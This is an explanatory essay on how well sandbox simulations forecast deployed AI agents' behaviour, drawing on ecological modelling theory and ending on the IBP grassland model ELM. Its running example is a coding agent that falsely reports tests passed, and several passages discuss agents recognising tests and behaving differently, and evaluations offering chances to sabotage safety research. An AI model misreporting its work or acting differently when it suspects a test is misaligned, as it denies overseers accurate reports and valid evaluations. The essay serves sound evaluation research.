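# Do More Detailed Simulations Better Predict How Deployed AI Agents Behave?

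## What it means for a simulation to predict an agent's behaviour

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over several steps to complete a task, usually by calling tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction as a large language model, which produces text, connected to software that gives it tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. Because an agent can delete files and send emails, developers test it before release in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions don't affect live systems. A pre-deployment simulation is a set of sandbox tests that imitates real use, and developers treat its results as a forecast of what the agent will do after release.

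Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evaluation gap". Making the simulation more realistic may improve the forecast, but that depends on what "realistic" means, because the word covers several properties that can change independently.

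Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its coding agent. It copies a software repository (the folder that holds a program's code and history) into a sandbox, asks the agent to fix a checkout page that crashes on empty carts, and records what happens. The agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. The company is particularly worried that the agent will say the tests passed when it never ran them. It runs many tasks and calculates the rate of false reports per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in reply. After release, it measures the same rate in real sessions.

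A simulation's predictive validity is how well the rate of a behaviour in the sandbox predicts its rate in real sessions. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes it from content validity, which is whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. Establishing predictive validity requires outcomes from real use, because inspecting the sandbox can't show how well it predicts them. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging agent evaluations by this standard, but acknowledges that it has no data linking its own rankings to deployed outcomes such as operator overrides or false alarms.

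### The parts of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely one part of a simulation matches the same part of the real setting. Parts of the same simulation can differ in fidelity. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test self-driving systems, gives the example of a simulator that is adequate for testing a car's planning but unsuitable for testing its perception, where sensor effects are central.

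For the coding agent, six parts matter:

1. The task mix, meaning what users ask for and how often.
2. Files and other state: the repository, but also half-finished changes, stale documentation and whatever sits in the database.
3. Tool responses, including errors and timeouts. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, warns that cut-down tool interfaces understate the difficulty of the real ones. Handing the agent only the relevant tools also spares it the work of choosing among them.
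4. The people and other agents involved. A scripted user cannot answer a question that the script did not foresee.
5. Duration. Reid and colleagues point out that short tests can miss behaviour that emerges only as agents adapt to one another.
6. The software around the model, above all the safety software: access controls, permission prompts, monitors. If the real product blocks a dangerous command and the sandbox lets it through, the company has tested a different product.

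A developer can raise any of these alone. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one technique that uses extra computation to make each simulated action more lifelike and another that places the model inside an imitation of a real coding product. Using both made the tests harder to tell from deployment than using either one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates the realism of the task from the realism of the environment. Its simulated coding assistant used a language model to play both the user and the tools. On ordinary tasks from real use, the best model tested could pick out the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When tasks in the same environment offered a chance to sabotage safety research, models still rated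 the transcripts as more test-like than real ones, so the difference came from the tasks.

Making one part of a simulation more detailed can also move different measurements in different directions. *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated audit of command-line agents, added tools that rebuild a user's working context, such as emails, expense reports and meeting notes. The agent's harm score fell from 98.6 to 88.2, while its catastrophic-risk score rose from 65.7 to 83.7 because the realistic material led it to produce more complete and usable outputs. Neither change shows that the simulation became better at predicting the agent's behaviour, since that would require comparison with a rate measured in real use.

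It would be convenient if the shortfalls simply added up. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) writes the gap as a sum with one term for each assumption that a benchmark makes:

*R*_D(*f*) − *R*_B(*f*) = Σ Γ_a

Here *f* is the model, *R*_D and *R*_B are its performance in deployment and on the benchmark, and Γ_a is the part of the gap due to assumption *a*. The paper offers this only as an approximation, because relaxing the assumptions in a different order can give different values of Γ_a. In the coding sandbox, for example, realistic error messages may have no effect when the repository is a toy that always compiles but a large effect when it is real, so the measured effect of better tool responses depends on whether the repository has already been made realistic.

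### Complexity, calibration and representativeness

A simulation's complexity is the number of processes, variables and parameters it contains, whether or not they are right. A parameter is a number that someone must measure, fit or guess, such as the share of commands that time out. If the company adds a simulated ticket tracker, a chat system and a dozen invented colleagues, the simulation becomes more complex, but its fidelity improves only if these additions resemble their real counterparts. A plain copy of the right repository is simple and still matches the original exactly.

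Calibration means fitting a simulation's parameters or outputs to real measurements. If 3% of commands time out in real use and none do in the sandbox, setting the sandbox's timeout rate to 3% calibrates it without adding a new process to the simulation. Reid and colleagues warn that as a simulation grows more complex, it can look more like a realistic system in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any one deployment. They also suggest a crude correction to the output, which is to multiply the failure rate *p* seen in simulation by a safety factor *n*, using a larger *n* for complex simulations with weak validation. Until real data are available, *n* has to be chosen by judgement.

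Representativeness is how closely the mix of situations in a test matches the mix in deployment. A sandbox can be excellent in every other respect and still be unrepresentative. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents, has real repositories, working environments and real test suites. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compared it with 4,782 sessions of software engineers using coding agents in JetBrains programming tools. In the benchmark, 93.8% of tasks are new features or bug fixes. In the real sessions, bug fixes accounted for 25.9% of user messages and new features for 18.9%. In the other messages, users asked for explanations, plans, reviews, commands to run and much else.

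A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between those two mixes can affect a forecast. Suppose an agent makes 4 false test reports per 100,000 turns on features and bug fixes and 20 on everything else, and the sandbox reproduces both rates perfectly. The forecast would be about 5 per 100,000 with the benchmark's mix, while the rate with the mix from real sessions would be about 13. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.6. Adding detail to the repositories would not fix this, but reweighting the results would, provided the test includes enough of the underrepresented tasks to measure their rate.

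Slinko and colleagues measure how closely a benchmark represents real sessions by comparing their distributions of session length, task type, and transitions between task types. For each, they compute *S* = 1 − JSD, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The final score is 100 times the geometric mean of the three values. Against a target of sessions with at least three user messages, the original one-message tasks score zero. Splitting each task into successive messages raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raises it to 77.8, with the same repositories and final tests throughout. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but produced no stable change in how many tasks they solved. The experiment was small, with three runs per condition and no significance tests, but it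 suggests that matching real use more closely can substantially change measured cost while hardly affecting the number of tasks solved.

There is also no single correct mix to copy. Slinko and colleagues found visibly different patterns in three public collections of coding sessions, so a developer has to name the intended use and measure that use. Matching broad labels is not enough either. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks and found measurably different kinds of code change even between benchmarks with the same task label.

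### Scoring a forecast

In the company example, using invented numbers, the previous version of the agent made 8 false test reports per 100,000 turns in real use. The sandbox forecasts a rate of 2 for the new version, but after release the rate was 10.

The forecast has the direction wrong, since it pointed to a fall and the rate rose. It also misses on size. A common measure of size is multiplicative error, the factor by which the forecast rate and the realised rate differ, whichever is larger:

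error = max(forecast ÷ realised, realised ÷ forecast)

In this example the ratio is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to check OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations up to a given point and has an unreleased model write the next response. A ratio is useful because a miss of 8 per 100,000 is trivial for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 but serious for one that occurs twice. A ratio doesn't work when a count is zero, so the paper first estimates the rate for *K* incidents in *N* turns as (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1).

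Direction and size can come apart, as these variations on the example show.

| Previous rate | Forecast | Realised rate | Direction | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | wrong | 5× | 1.25× |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | right | 5× | 10× |
| 8 | 7 | 10 | wrong | 1.4× | 1.25× |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | right | 1.2× | 1.25× |

Real forecasts can also get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce extremist content in 1.3 per 100,000 turns, compared with 0.9 for its predecessor, and then measured 4.6.

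The last column of the table gives the baseline that any simulation has to beat, which is a prediction that the previous version's real rate will not change. Weather forecasters call this persistence, and *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, defines a forecast's skill as its accuracy relative to a reference of this kind. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, showed that persistence is a harder test of a weather forecast's added value than random guessing. It is a hard test for simulations of AI agents too, because the old rate comes from real users with real files and real tools, the conditions a sandbox is meant to reproduce. In the original example, the baseline prediction of 8 was more accurate than the simulation's.

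A baseline that always predicts "no change" cannot identify which behaviours will shift, which is what a developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know. The meteorologists' guide distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value to someone making a decision. It gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate and nearly useless. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness for a similar reason. With 10 false reports per 100,000 turns, predicting "no false report" every time is right on 99.99% of turns but misses every false report.

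The predicted direction also depends on which rates the company compares. It forecast a fall because it compared the new version's sandbox rate (2) with the old version's rate in real use (8). Suppose it had also run the old version through the same sandbox and found a rate of 1.6. The simulated rate would then rise from 1.6 to 2, correctly predicting an increase. Multiplying the old real rate by the same ratio, 1.25, gives a forecast of 10, which matches what happened. This improvement comes from calibrating the sandbox's output, without adding any detail to the simulation. The calibration works only if the sandbox understates both versions' rates by the same factor, which would not hold if the new version relied heavily on a badly simulated tool. Williams and colleagues judge direction by comparing simulated rates for both models.

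Developers often want to know only which of several candidate models behaves best, in which case the simulation only needs to rank them correctly. If the sandbox gives three models rates of 1, 2 and 4, and real use gives 5, 10 and 20, the ranking is correct even though every rate is five times too low. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a milder case. On some tasks, scores on the cases available during development were 13 to 19 points higher than scores on hidden cases, but their order was mostly the same. Choosing by the inflated scores still achieved 66 to 83% of the gain possible with knowledge of the hidden results.

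Chance affects all these scores. Two incidents in 100,000 turns are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. Even with a million turns for each version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 and 10 per 100,000 about one time in seven. If a simulation appears to get the direction of so small a change wrong, that is weak evidence against it.

### Three uses of simulation

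Forecasting the rate of a behaviour is the most demanding use of a sandbox. It requires the right mix of tasks, conditions roughly like those the agent will meet in use, and a large sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Finding unknown failures is easier in one respect, because a single clear instance can show that a behaviour exists. For this purpose, covering a broad range of situations matters more than getting their proportions right. The company's sandbox understated the rate of false test reports fivefold, but it produced some, and a person reading the transcripts could have discovered the problem.

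Stress-testing looks for rare dangers by making them more likely. The company might leave a fake production password in the repository, break the test runner and tell the agent that the deadline is ten minutes away. The resulting failure rate doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, but the test can still show what the agent does under those conditions, unless the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million representative conversations. Reid and colleagues therefore prefer adversarial tests to repeated normal runs for such risks. A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that when testers find no risks, the risks may still be high, particularly if the testers had limited access or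 resources.

These uses can conflict. Slinko and colleagues note that tuning a benchmark to match observed frequencies leaves it with almost no rare requests, such as commands that destroy data. They recommend building separate stress tests for these and reporting the results apart from those of the representative core.

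## Theory: why added detail can reduce or increase error

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants its sandbox to forecast the rate of false test reports and is considering adding a simulated ticket tracker. The tracker may add an influence on the agent's real-world behavior that the sandbox had left out. But the company would also have to estimate new quantities, such as how often a ticket contradicts the user's request, and some of those estimates will be wrong. The forecast improves only if including the missing influence reduces error more than the bad estimates increase it.

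### Bias and variance

Let *y* be the rate that the company observes after release, μ the underlying rate, and ε the chance difference between them, so that *y* = μ + ε. Let *ŷ* be the sandbox's forecast. The company estimated the sandbox's parameters from a limited set of logs, and a different month of logs would have given slightly different parameters and a different forecast. Call the average of all those possible forecasts *m*. The error of the forecast is then

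*ŷ* − *y* = (*m* − μ) + (*ŷ* − *m*) − ε

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross terms disappear, because *ŷ* − *m* and ε both average zero and are unrelated to each other. That leaves

E[(*ŷ* − *y*)²] = (*m* − μ)² + E[(*ŷ* − *m*)²] + E[ε²]

or, in words, expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible noise. Bias comes from what the sandbox leaves out or gets structurally wrong, and more logs would not remove it. Variance comes from parameters that the company knows only roughly. Noise is luck in the real world, which no simulation can forecast. Adding a process lowers the bias if the process matters, and adds variance through each poorly known parameter.

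This variance is different from the scatter between runs of a single sandbox. More runs reduce that scatter, but if the sandbox's commands time out 6% of the time and real ones 3%, more runs won't correct the difference. A company that has built only one sandbox can't tell whether such an error comes from variance or bias.

An invented example shows the balance between bias and variance. A bare sandbox has a squared bias of 1.00, and the company can add up to four components, starting with the most important. The last three columns give squared bias plus variance when each component adds a variance of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.15. They leave out noise, which is the same throughout.

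| Components added | Squared bias | Error at 0.01 each | Error at 0.05 each | Error at 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | **0.46** |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.12 | **0.24** | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.06 | **0.10** | 0.26 | 0.66 |

A component is worth adding when it reduces squared bias by more than it increases variance. The third component reduces squared bias by 0.07, so it is worth adding if it increases variance by 0.05 but not if it increases variance by 0.15. If each component adds only 0.01, every additional component in the table reduces error. The right amount of detail therefore depends on how well the company can measure its parameters. Better measurement can also reduce error more than adding components does. If the company has two components and better logs reduce the variance of each from 0.15 to 0.05,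 its error falls from 0.46 to 0.26, which is lower than it could reach with any number of components at the old data quality.

How well a simulation matches past data is a poor guide to how much detail it should have. Clark (2019), in *Model fitting in ecology*, notes that extra parameters improve a regression's fit to the data used to set them, but often worsen its performance under other conditions. If a company tunes a sandbox until it reproduces last month's logs, the match is therefore only weak evidence that the sandbox will predict how the agent behaves in future.

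How much variance a parameter adds depends on what the simulation does with it. Alonso, in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, a paper about urban planning, uses the standard formula for the error *e*_z in an output *z* calculated from inputs *x*_i:

*e*_z² = Σ *f*_i² *e*_i² + Σ_{i≠j} *f*_i *f*_j *e*_i *e*_j *r*_ij

Here *e*_i is the error in input *i*, *f*_i is how fast the output changes with that input, and *r*_ij is the correlation between the inputs. Take two inputs, 10 ± 1 and 8 ± 1, with independent errors. Their sum is 18 ± 1.4, a relative error of 8%, which is smaller than that of either input. Their difference is 2 ± 1.4, a relative error of 70%.

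Subtraction matters because developers often want to know how much a rate changed between two versions of an agent. If both versions run in the same sandbox, most of its faults shift both rates in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the error in the difference falls from 70% to 22%. This is why it helped to run the old version through the sandbox too in the earlier example.

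### O'Neill's error analysis

Ecologists met this problem early because they were building large models of lakes and forests from sparse measurements. In 1973, R. V. O'Neill proposed that such models have an optimum complexity. Rastetter summarises the argument in *Modeling for Understanding v. Modeling for Numbers*. Adding processes reduces systematic error because the model includes more of what drives the system. But each process also needs parameters, and errors in estimating them spread through the model and accumulate. Total error is therefore smallest at an intermediate level of complexity.

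Alonso gives a numerical example for planners. A crude model has a 30% error, mostly because it describes the phenomenon badly. A second model describes the phenomenon perfectly but multiplies five inputs, each with a 10% error, so its total error is about 22% and it is the better choice. In a country with poorer data, the crude model's error rises to 40%. The second model's inputs now have errors of 20% each, which raises its total error to about 45%. The crude model now forecasts better, even though its description of the phenomenon has not improved.

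Error can accumulate faster than these figures suggest. Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner (1980), in *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model*, drew the parameters of a two-variable model at random from within 10% of their expected values. The relative spread of the output could be up to ten times that of the parameters. They then set limits on the model's acceptable behaviour at four points in time, which reduced the total error. So checking a simulation's outputs against even a few known values can limit some of the error from its parameters.

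Rastetter points out that added detail is guaranteed to reduce systematic error, as O'Neill's curve assumes, only if the modeller understands the structure of the system. Otherwise the new process may be unrelated to the real mechanism, and systematic error can rise too. In the invented table, bias would then rise along with variance. Suppose the company adds simulated colleagues who answer every question immediately and correctly. Real colleagues are slow and sometimes wrong, and an agent that never has to wait for an answer has less reason to guess. The sandbox may then forecast worse than it did without the colleagues. The COMPLEX experiment on carbon-cycle models later tested O'Neill's trade-off directly, but there is no formula for determining in advance whether a modeller has understood the structure.

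If mechanisms are so hard to estimate, a forecaster might do without them. Rastetter thinks that purely statistical models usually predict better than mechanistic ones in biology, provided there are enough data and the forecast stays within the conditions those data cover. For example, a five-year study of 11,000 people aged 65 or over found that men who smoked died at 2.1 times the rate of men who never had. Rastetter can't imagine a model of the underlying biology that would predict this as well. But statistical models are weak at extrapolating beyond their data. Nobody can wait 200 years to see how forests respond to more carbon dioxide, so ecologists experiment on individual trees and soils for a few years and combine the results in a mechanistic model.

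A developer faces much the same choice. The "no change" baseline is a statistical forecast that suits a minor update. If the new version has tools that no earlier version had, the old rate provides little information about them, so the developer has to simulate the tools and make the estimates that this requires.

### Levins and the dispute over trade-offs

O'Neill's argument concerns only error, but Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, had made the broader claim that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision together. Levins first considered the "brute force" approach, a one-to-one copy of nature that might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not solve the equations, and a solution would have meant nothing to a human reader. The objection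 about computers is now outdated, but the objections about measurement and interpretation still apply.

Modellers therefore give up generality, realism or precision. In Levins's account, fishery biologists gave up generality to make testable numerical predictions about particular populations over short periods. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism by leaving out complications such as time lags, and hoped that many of their false assumptions would cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be greater than another. For an AI agent, the equivalents might be, respectively, a sandbox copied from a single customer's systems, a stylised test with exact scores, and a forecast that a rate will rise, with no estimate of how much.

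Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that the three aims need not conflict. Under their formal definitions, quoted by Plutynski (2006), a model is more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect, and precise if it generates point predictions. By these definitions, a modeller can sometimes make a model more realistic without making it less general. For example, a modeller can add a term for predators, whose coefficient may be zero, to an equation for population growth. The new equation covers every population that the old one did and takes account of one more variable.

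Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that the claim was about maximising the three qualities, not increasing them. Someone with a poor model can easily improve it in every respect, but such improvements become harder to find as the model gets better, until any further gain in one quality reduces another. Levins asked why anyone would stop adding terms if extra terms always improved everything. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins by arguing that the trade-off is a practical one, which arises because biological systems are complex and modellers' abilities are limited, so a counterexample about the formal properties of equations does not refute it. Matthewson and Weisberg, in *The Structure of Trade-offs in Model Building*, examined the formal question and found several trade-offs between the precision of parameters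 and two kinds of generality.

Orzack and Sober seem right that logic alone doesn't require a more realistic model to be worse in other ways. But the practical tradeoff is what matters to someone building a sandbox with a fixed budget and a few weeks of logs.

Levins also argues in his reply that adding true details can make a model less realistic. The statement that plants need nutrients is general and true. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model is more specific, but it now implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter. Similarly, a sandbox might interrupt the agent at the overall rate found in real sessions. If the company replaces this with a detailed simulation of email and chat but leaves out comments from code reviewers, the interruptions are more lifelike, but there are fewer of them than in real sessions.

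Since every model contains false assumptions, Levins suggested building several models with different assumptions and trusting the conclusions they share: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Alonso proposed averaging simple models for the same reason. In Alonso's example, a structurally perfect model that multiplies eight inputs, each with a 10% error, has an error of 28%. The average of four crude models, each using two of the inputs and each with a 40% structural error, has an error of 23%. Averaging helps only if the crude models are wrong in different ways. It would not reduce a 40% structural error that all four shared, and four sandboxes built from one template and one simulated user would probably share much of their error.

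### Different simulations that fit equally well

When a simulation has many parameters and the data are limited, different sets of parameter values can fit the data equally well. Modellers call this equifinality. It is a problem for prediction because sets that fit past data equally well may produce different forecasts.

Suppose the company finds that 1% of real commands time out with an ambiguous error message, after which the agent tends to assume that its tests passed. One engineer builds a sandbox in which 4% of commands time out and a quarter of the timeout messages are ambiguous. Another builds one in which 2% time out and half of the messages are ambiguous. Both sandboxes reproduce the 1%. The product team then rewrites the error messages so that only a tenth are ambiguous. Ambiguous timeouts now occur in 0.4% of commands in the first sandbox and 0.2% in the second. The engineers could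 have learned which sandbox to believe by spending an afternoon counting real timeouts, since the original 1% figure fits both.

The ambiguity can extend to a model's structure as well as its parameter values. *Hard or Soft Environmental Systems?* (Beck, 1981) describes a model of algal growth in Saginaw Bay, Lake Huron, which assumed that only the scarcest factor limited growth. Its makers had calibrated it to field data, and laboratory experiments supported the assumption. They later acknowledged that a version in which all the factors limit growth together could probably have matched the same field data, almost certainly with different values for all the other parameters.

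Beck blames "surplus content", the parts of a model that field data cannot determine. Large models have more of it, which Beck says creates a dilemma. A large model may correctly predict a future that differs from the past, but its users have little reason to trust the prediction because it depends on untested parts. A small model has well-measured parameters but describes only past behaviour, so its users may be confident in a wrong prediction.

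Beck advises starting with a simple model and adding to it only when the evidence rules out anything simpler. Absurd parameter values are a useful warning. In one river study, the model could match the data only with a negative rate for the river's uptake of oxygen from the air, so the modellers concluded that its structure was wrong. Similarly, if a sandbox can match the observed rate of false reports only when 40% of its commands time out, but only 3% time out in the logs, the sandbox is missing some other cause of false reports.

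### Effective dimensions

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure complexity, since many of them may have no influence on the result. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, count only what matters. They treat each uncertain parameter as a random variable, run the model many times, and divide the variance of the output into parts due to single parameters, pairs, triplets and so on. From this they obtain two numbers:

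- *k*_t is the number of influential parameters, meaning those responsible for more than 5% of the output's variance, alone or in combination with others.
- *k*_s is the size of the largest combinations needed to explain 99% of the variance. If single parameters and pairs are enough, *k*_s is 2.

Errors in parameters compound when an outcome depends on a combination of conditions. Suppose a false report requires a slow test suite, a timeout and an ambiguous message, and the company's estimate of each one's frequency has a relative standard deviation of 50%. If the frequencies multiply and their errors are independent, the relative spread of the result is √(1.25*ᵏ* − 1) for *k* factors, which is 50% for one factor, 75% for two and 98% for three. With three factors, single parameters account for 79% of the variance, interactions between pairs for 20% and the three-way interaction for the remaining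 1.6%, so both *k*_t and *k*_s are 3. If three equal quantities with the same relative errors were added instead, the spread would be 29%.

Puy and colleagues first tested the idea on a standard test function with random coefficients and on more than two million artificial models built from 13 basic curves. The spread of the output tended to grow with the number of parameters and the order of their interactions. The spread still grew when they kept the number of parameters at 15 and only added interactions.

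They then turned to working models. One follows radioactive material from a waste repository through a buffer and the surrounding rock to drinking water. As they added these stages, *k*_t rose from 1 to 2, then to 5 and 6, and the spread widened each time, most when the material entered the rock. Among three epidemic models, the most detailed, which includes several vaccination strategies, gave the most uncertain results. The middle one had higher effective dimensions than the simplest but almost the same spread, so the relation is a tendency with exceptions.

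Puy and colleagues' most instructive example is irrigation. Estimating the water a crop needs requires an equation for evaporation from soil and plants. About 50 are available, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When they let the model choose between those two at random, its effective dimensions rose only slightly, but its output became far more uncertain. The narrower range from either equation alone was no more accurate, because it left out the disagreement between them.

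Puy and colleagues deliberately examined models without data to check them against, so they measured variance but could not measure bias. Their results give a reason to distrust a detailed simulation that reports a single number as though it were certain, but they don't establish that a simpler one would be closer to the truth. Puy and colleagues also accept that detail is useful for exploring how a system might behave, since a fuller model can reveal behaviour that nobody expected. For a sandbox, the case for detail is therefore stronger when searching for unknown failures than when forecasting rates.

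### Errors that cancel

Adding accurate detail to a simulation can make its forecast worse, even when every parameter is known. This happens when the simulation contains compensating errors, which push the forecast in opposite directions and partly cancel, and the added detail corrects only one of them.

Suppose the real rate is 10 false reports per 100,000 turns. The sandbox's simulated users are too patient, which halves the rate, and its test runner times out too often, which doubles it. The forecast is 10 × ½ × 2 = 10, which is right. If an engineer then makes the users as impatient as real ones, the forecast rises to 20. If the engineer had fixed the test runner instead, the forecast would have fallen to 5. Either fix alone makes the sandbox more faithful but makes the forecast wrong by a factor of two.

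More generally, if we measure each fault in doublings, so that halving a rate counts as −1 and doubling it as +1, two faults *b*₁ and *b*₂ give a combined error of *b*₁ + *b*₂. Repairing the first leaves *b*₂, so the repair helps only if |*b*₂| < |*b*₁ + *b*₂|. This always holds when the faults have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the repair helps only when the repaired fault is more than twice as large as the other, and repairing the smaller fault always makes the forecast worse. A developer who fixes the easy faults first may therefore see the forecasts get worse for some time before they improve.

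The faults are worth fixing even when the total comes out right, because they may not cancel out in the next version of the agent. Suppose that version reruns any test that times out, so timeouts no longer matter, and the real rate falls to 6. The fault in the test runner now has no effect, but the patient users still halve the rate, so the sandbox forecasts 3. An accurate forecast for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next forecast will be accurate. Comparing each part of the simulation with its real counterpart, such as simulated users with real users and simulated timeouts with real timeouts, can reveal faults that don't show up in the total.

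### How far this applies to AI agents

An ecologist who models a lake has to write equations for how fish eat, grow and die, and errors in those equations are among the largest in the model. In a sandbox, the developer runs the real agent and simulates only its surroundings. This removes a large source of error and makes a sandbox more like a laboratory experiment on live fish than a model of a lake. The trade-off between bias and variance still applies, but only to the surroundings. Sandboxes are also subject to Beck's warning that a growth rate measured in a laboratory tank does not necessarily hold in a lake.

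Some parts of an agent's surroundings are better understood than others. Beck contrasts "hard" systems such as electrical circuits, which theory predicts well and experimenters can manipulate freely, with "soft" ones such as societies. A sandbox contains both kinds. A copied repository may hold thousands of files but adds hardly any parameters to estimate, so it resembles the 0.01 column of the invented table, where more detail is always better. A simulated user's parameters, such as patience, knowledge and mood, are mostly guesses. This kind of detail belongs nearer the 0.15 column, so ecology's case against complexity is much stronger for simulated users than for copied software.

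Developers can also change one input while holding everything else fixed, which was not possible with Beck's lakes. For example, they can double the timeout rate, rerun the same tasks and measure how much the rate of false reports changes. This gives them *f*_i in Alonso's formula, which they can use to decide which inputs to measure more accurately. Alonso recommends starting with inputs that strongly affect the output and have large errors, after allowing for the cost of measuring them. Developers don't need a better estimate of a parameter that has little effect on the output.

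Agents are also harder to simulate than ecosystems because they can notice errors in the simulation. A small error in an ecosystem model will often average out over many organisms and seasons, although Mankin and colleagues found that it can also grow. If an agent sees a file dated in the future, or a database in which every customer has the same surname, it may conclude that it is in a test and behave differently from then on. The flaw is present in every run, so averaging over more runs will not remove its effect.

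This could make error rise with complexity even when each component is mostly right. Suppose each added component has a 5% chance of containing a detail that reveals the test to the agent. The chance that at least one does so is 40% with ten components and 64% with twenty. If the agent makes 10 false reports per 100,000 turns when it suspects nothing and 2 when it suspects a test, a single revealing detail makes the forecast one-fifth of the true rate. This calculation leaves out the opposite effect, since a nearly empty sandbox can also look suspicious and a well-made component may remove a clue. Still, unlike someone modeling fish, a developer should check what each addition looks like to the agent.

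Another difficulty is that users change their habits in response to an agent. Rastetter describes a similar problem in ecology, warning that short experiments on the parts of an ecosystem do not reveal the slow feedbacks that appear once the parts are connected. If the new version of an agent makes more false reports, some users will start asking to see the test output, and the agent may then make fewer. Logs from the previous version cannot show this change, so fitting simulated users to them more carefully would not capture it.

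However, developers have a big advantage over someone forecasting a forest two centuries ahead, because they see the outcome within weeks. Puy and colleagues were concerned with models that nobody can check. A company that releases a new version every few months can compare each forecast with what happened and begin to separate bias from variance in its forecasts. OpenAI has already broken down its forecast errors by source.

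## The record of large ecosystem simulation projects

In the late 1960s, American ecologists set out to predict the behaviour of whole ecosystems by simulating all their main parts at once. They worked within the International Biological Program (IBP), a worldwide research effort that ran from 1964 to 1974. *Big Science and Big Data in Biology* (Aronova, Baker and Oreskes, 2010) traces the program's design to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists around the world took coordinated measurements of the Earth. The IBP's planners hoped to coordinate the study of living things in the same way.

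The most ambitious American part of the program divided the country into five large ecological regions, or biomes: tundra, grassland, desert, coniferous forest and deciduous forest. Each biome team was to produce a model of the total ecosystem, and the planners expected these models to provide a basis for managing the planet's ecosystems. According to *Tundra Biome Research in Alaska*, the tundra team's aims included gaining a "predictive understanding" of how the wet arctic tundra operates and helping with practical problems such as environmental degradation.

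The Grassland Biome, which George Van Dyne directed from Fort Collins, Colorado, was supposed to be the example for the other four. Van Dyne and Anway report in *A Research Program for and the Process of Building and Testing Grassland Ecosystem Models* that some 200 scientists took part. They collected data at 11 sites, ranging from desert grassland to tallgrass prairie, and developed more than 50 models. Most of the modelling effort went into one, called ELM.

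### How ELM worked

ELM's builders wanted to know how plant growth responds to grazing, soil water, temperature, and added nitrogen and phosphorus, so field crews at each major site compared land that large animals had barely grazed for years with heavily grazed land. At some sites, especially Pawnee, they also irrigated plots, fertilised them, or treated them with herbicides and insecticides. The models were meant to predict the general effects of such interventions as well as the ordinary course of a season.

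The model had seven linked submodels:

- The abiotic submodel tracked water and heat through the air, the plant canopy and the soil.
- The producer submodel followed up to ten plant species or groups through seven stages of the growing season.
- The mammal submodel covered feeding, weight and population.
- The grasshopper submodel covered hatching, growth, feeding and death.
- The decomposer submodel calculated how fast microbes broke down dead material at several depths.
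- The nitrogen and phosphorus submodels moved these two nutrients between soil, plants and microbes.

Weather came from outside the model, as daily records of rain, humidity, cloud, wind and temperature. Inside it, the modellers divided the grassland into compartments, such as live shoots, dead roots or soil nitrate. The amount in a compartment is a state variable, and a process that moves material from one compartment to another, such as grazing or decay, is a flow. If *x*_i is the amount in compartment *i* and *F*_ji is the rate of flow from *j* to *i*, a difference equation updates the compartment at each time step Δ*t*:

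*x*_i(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*_i(*t*) + Δ*t* × (Σ_j *F*_ji − Σ_j *F*_ij)

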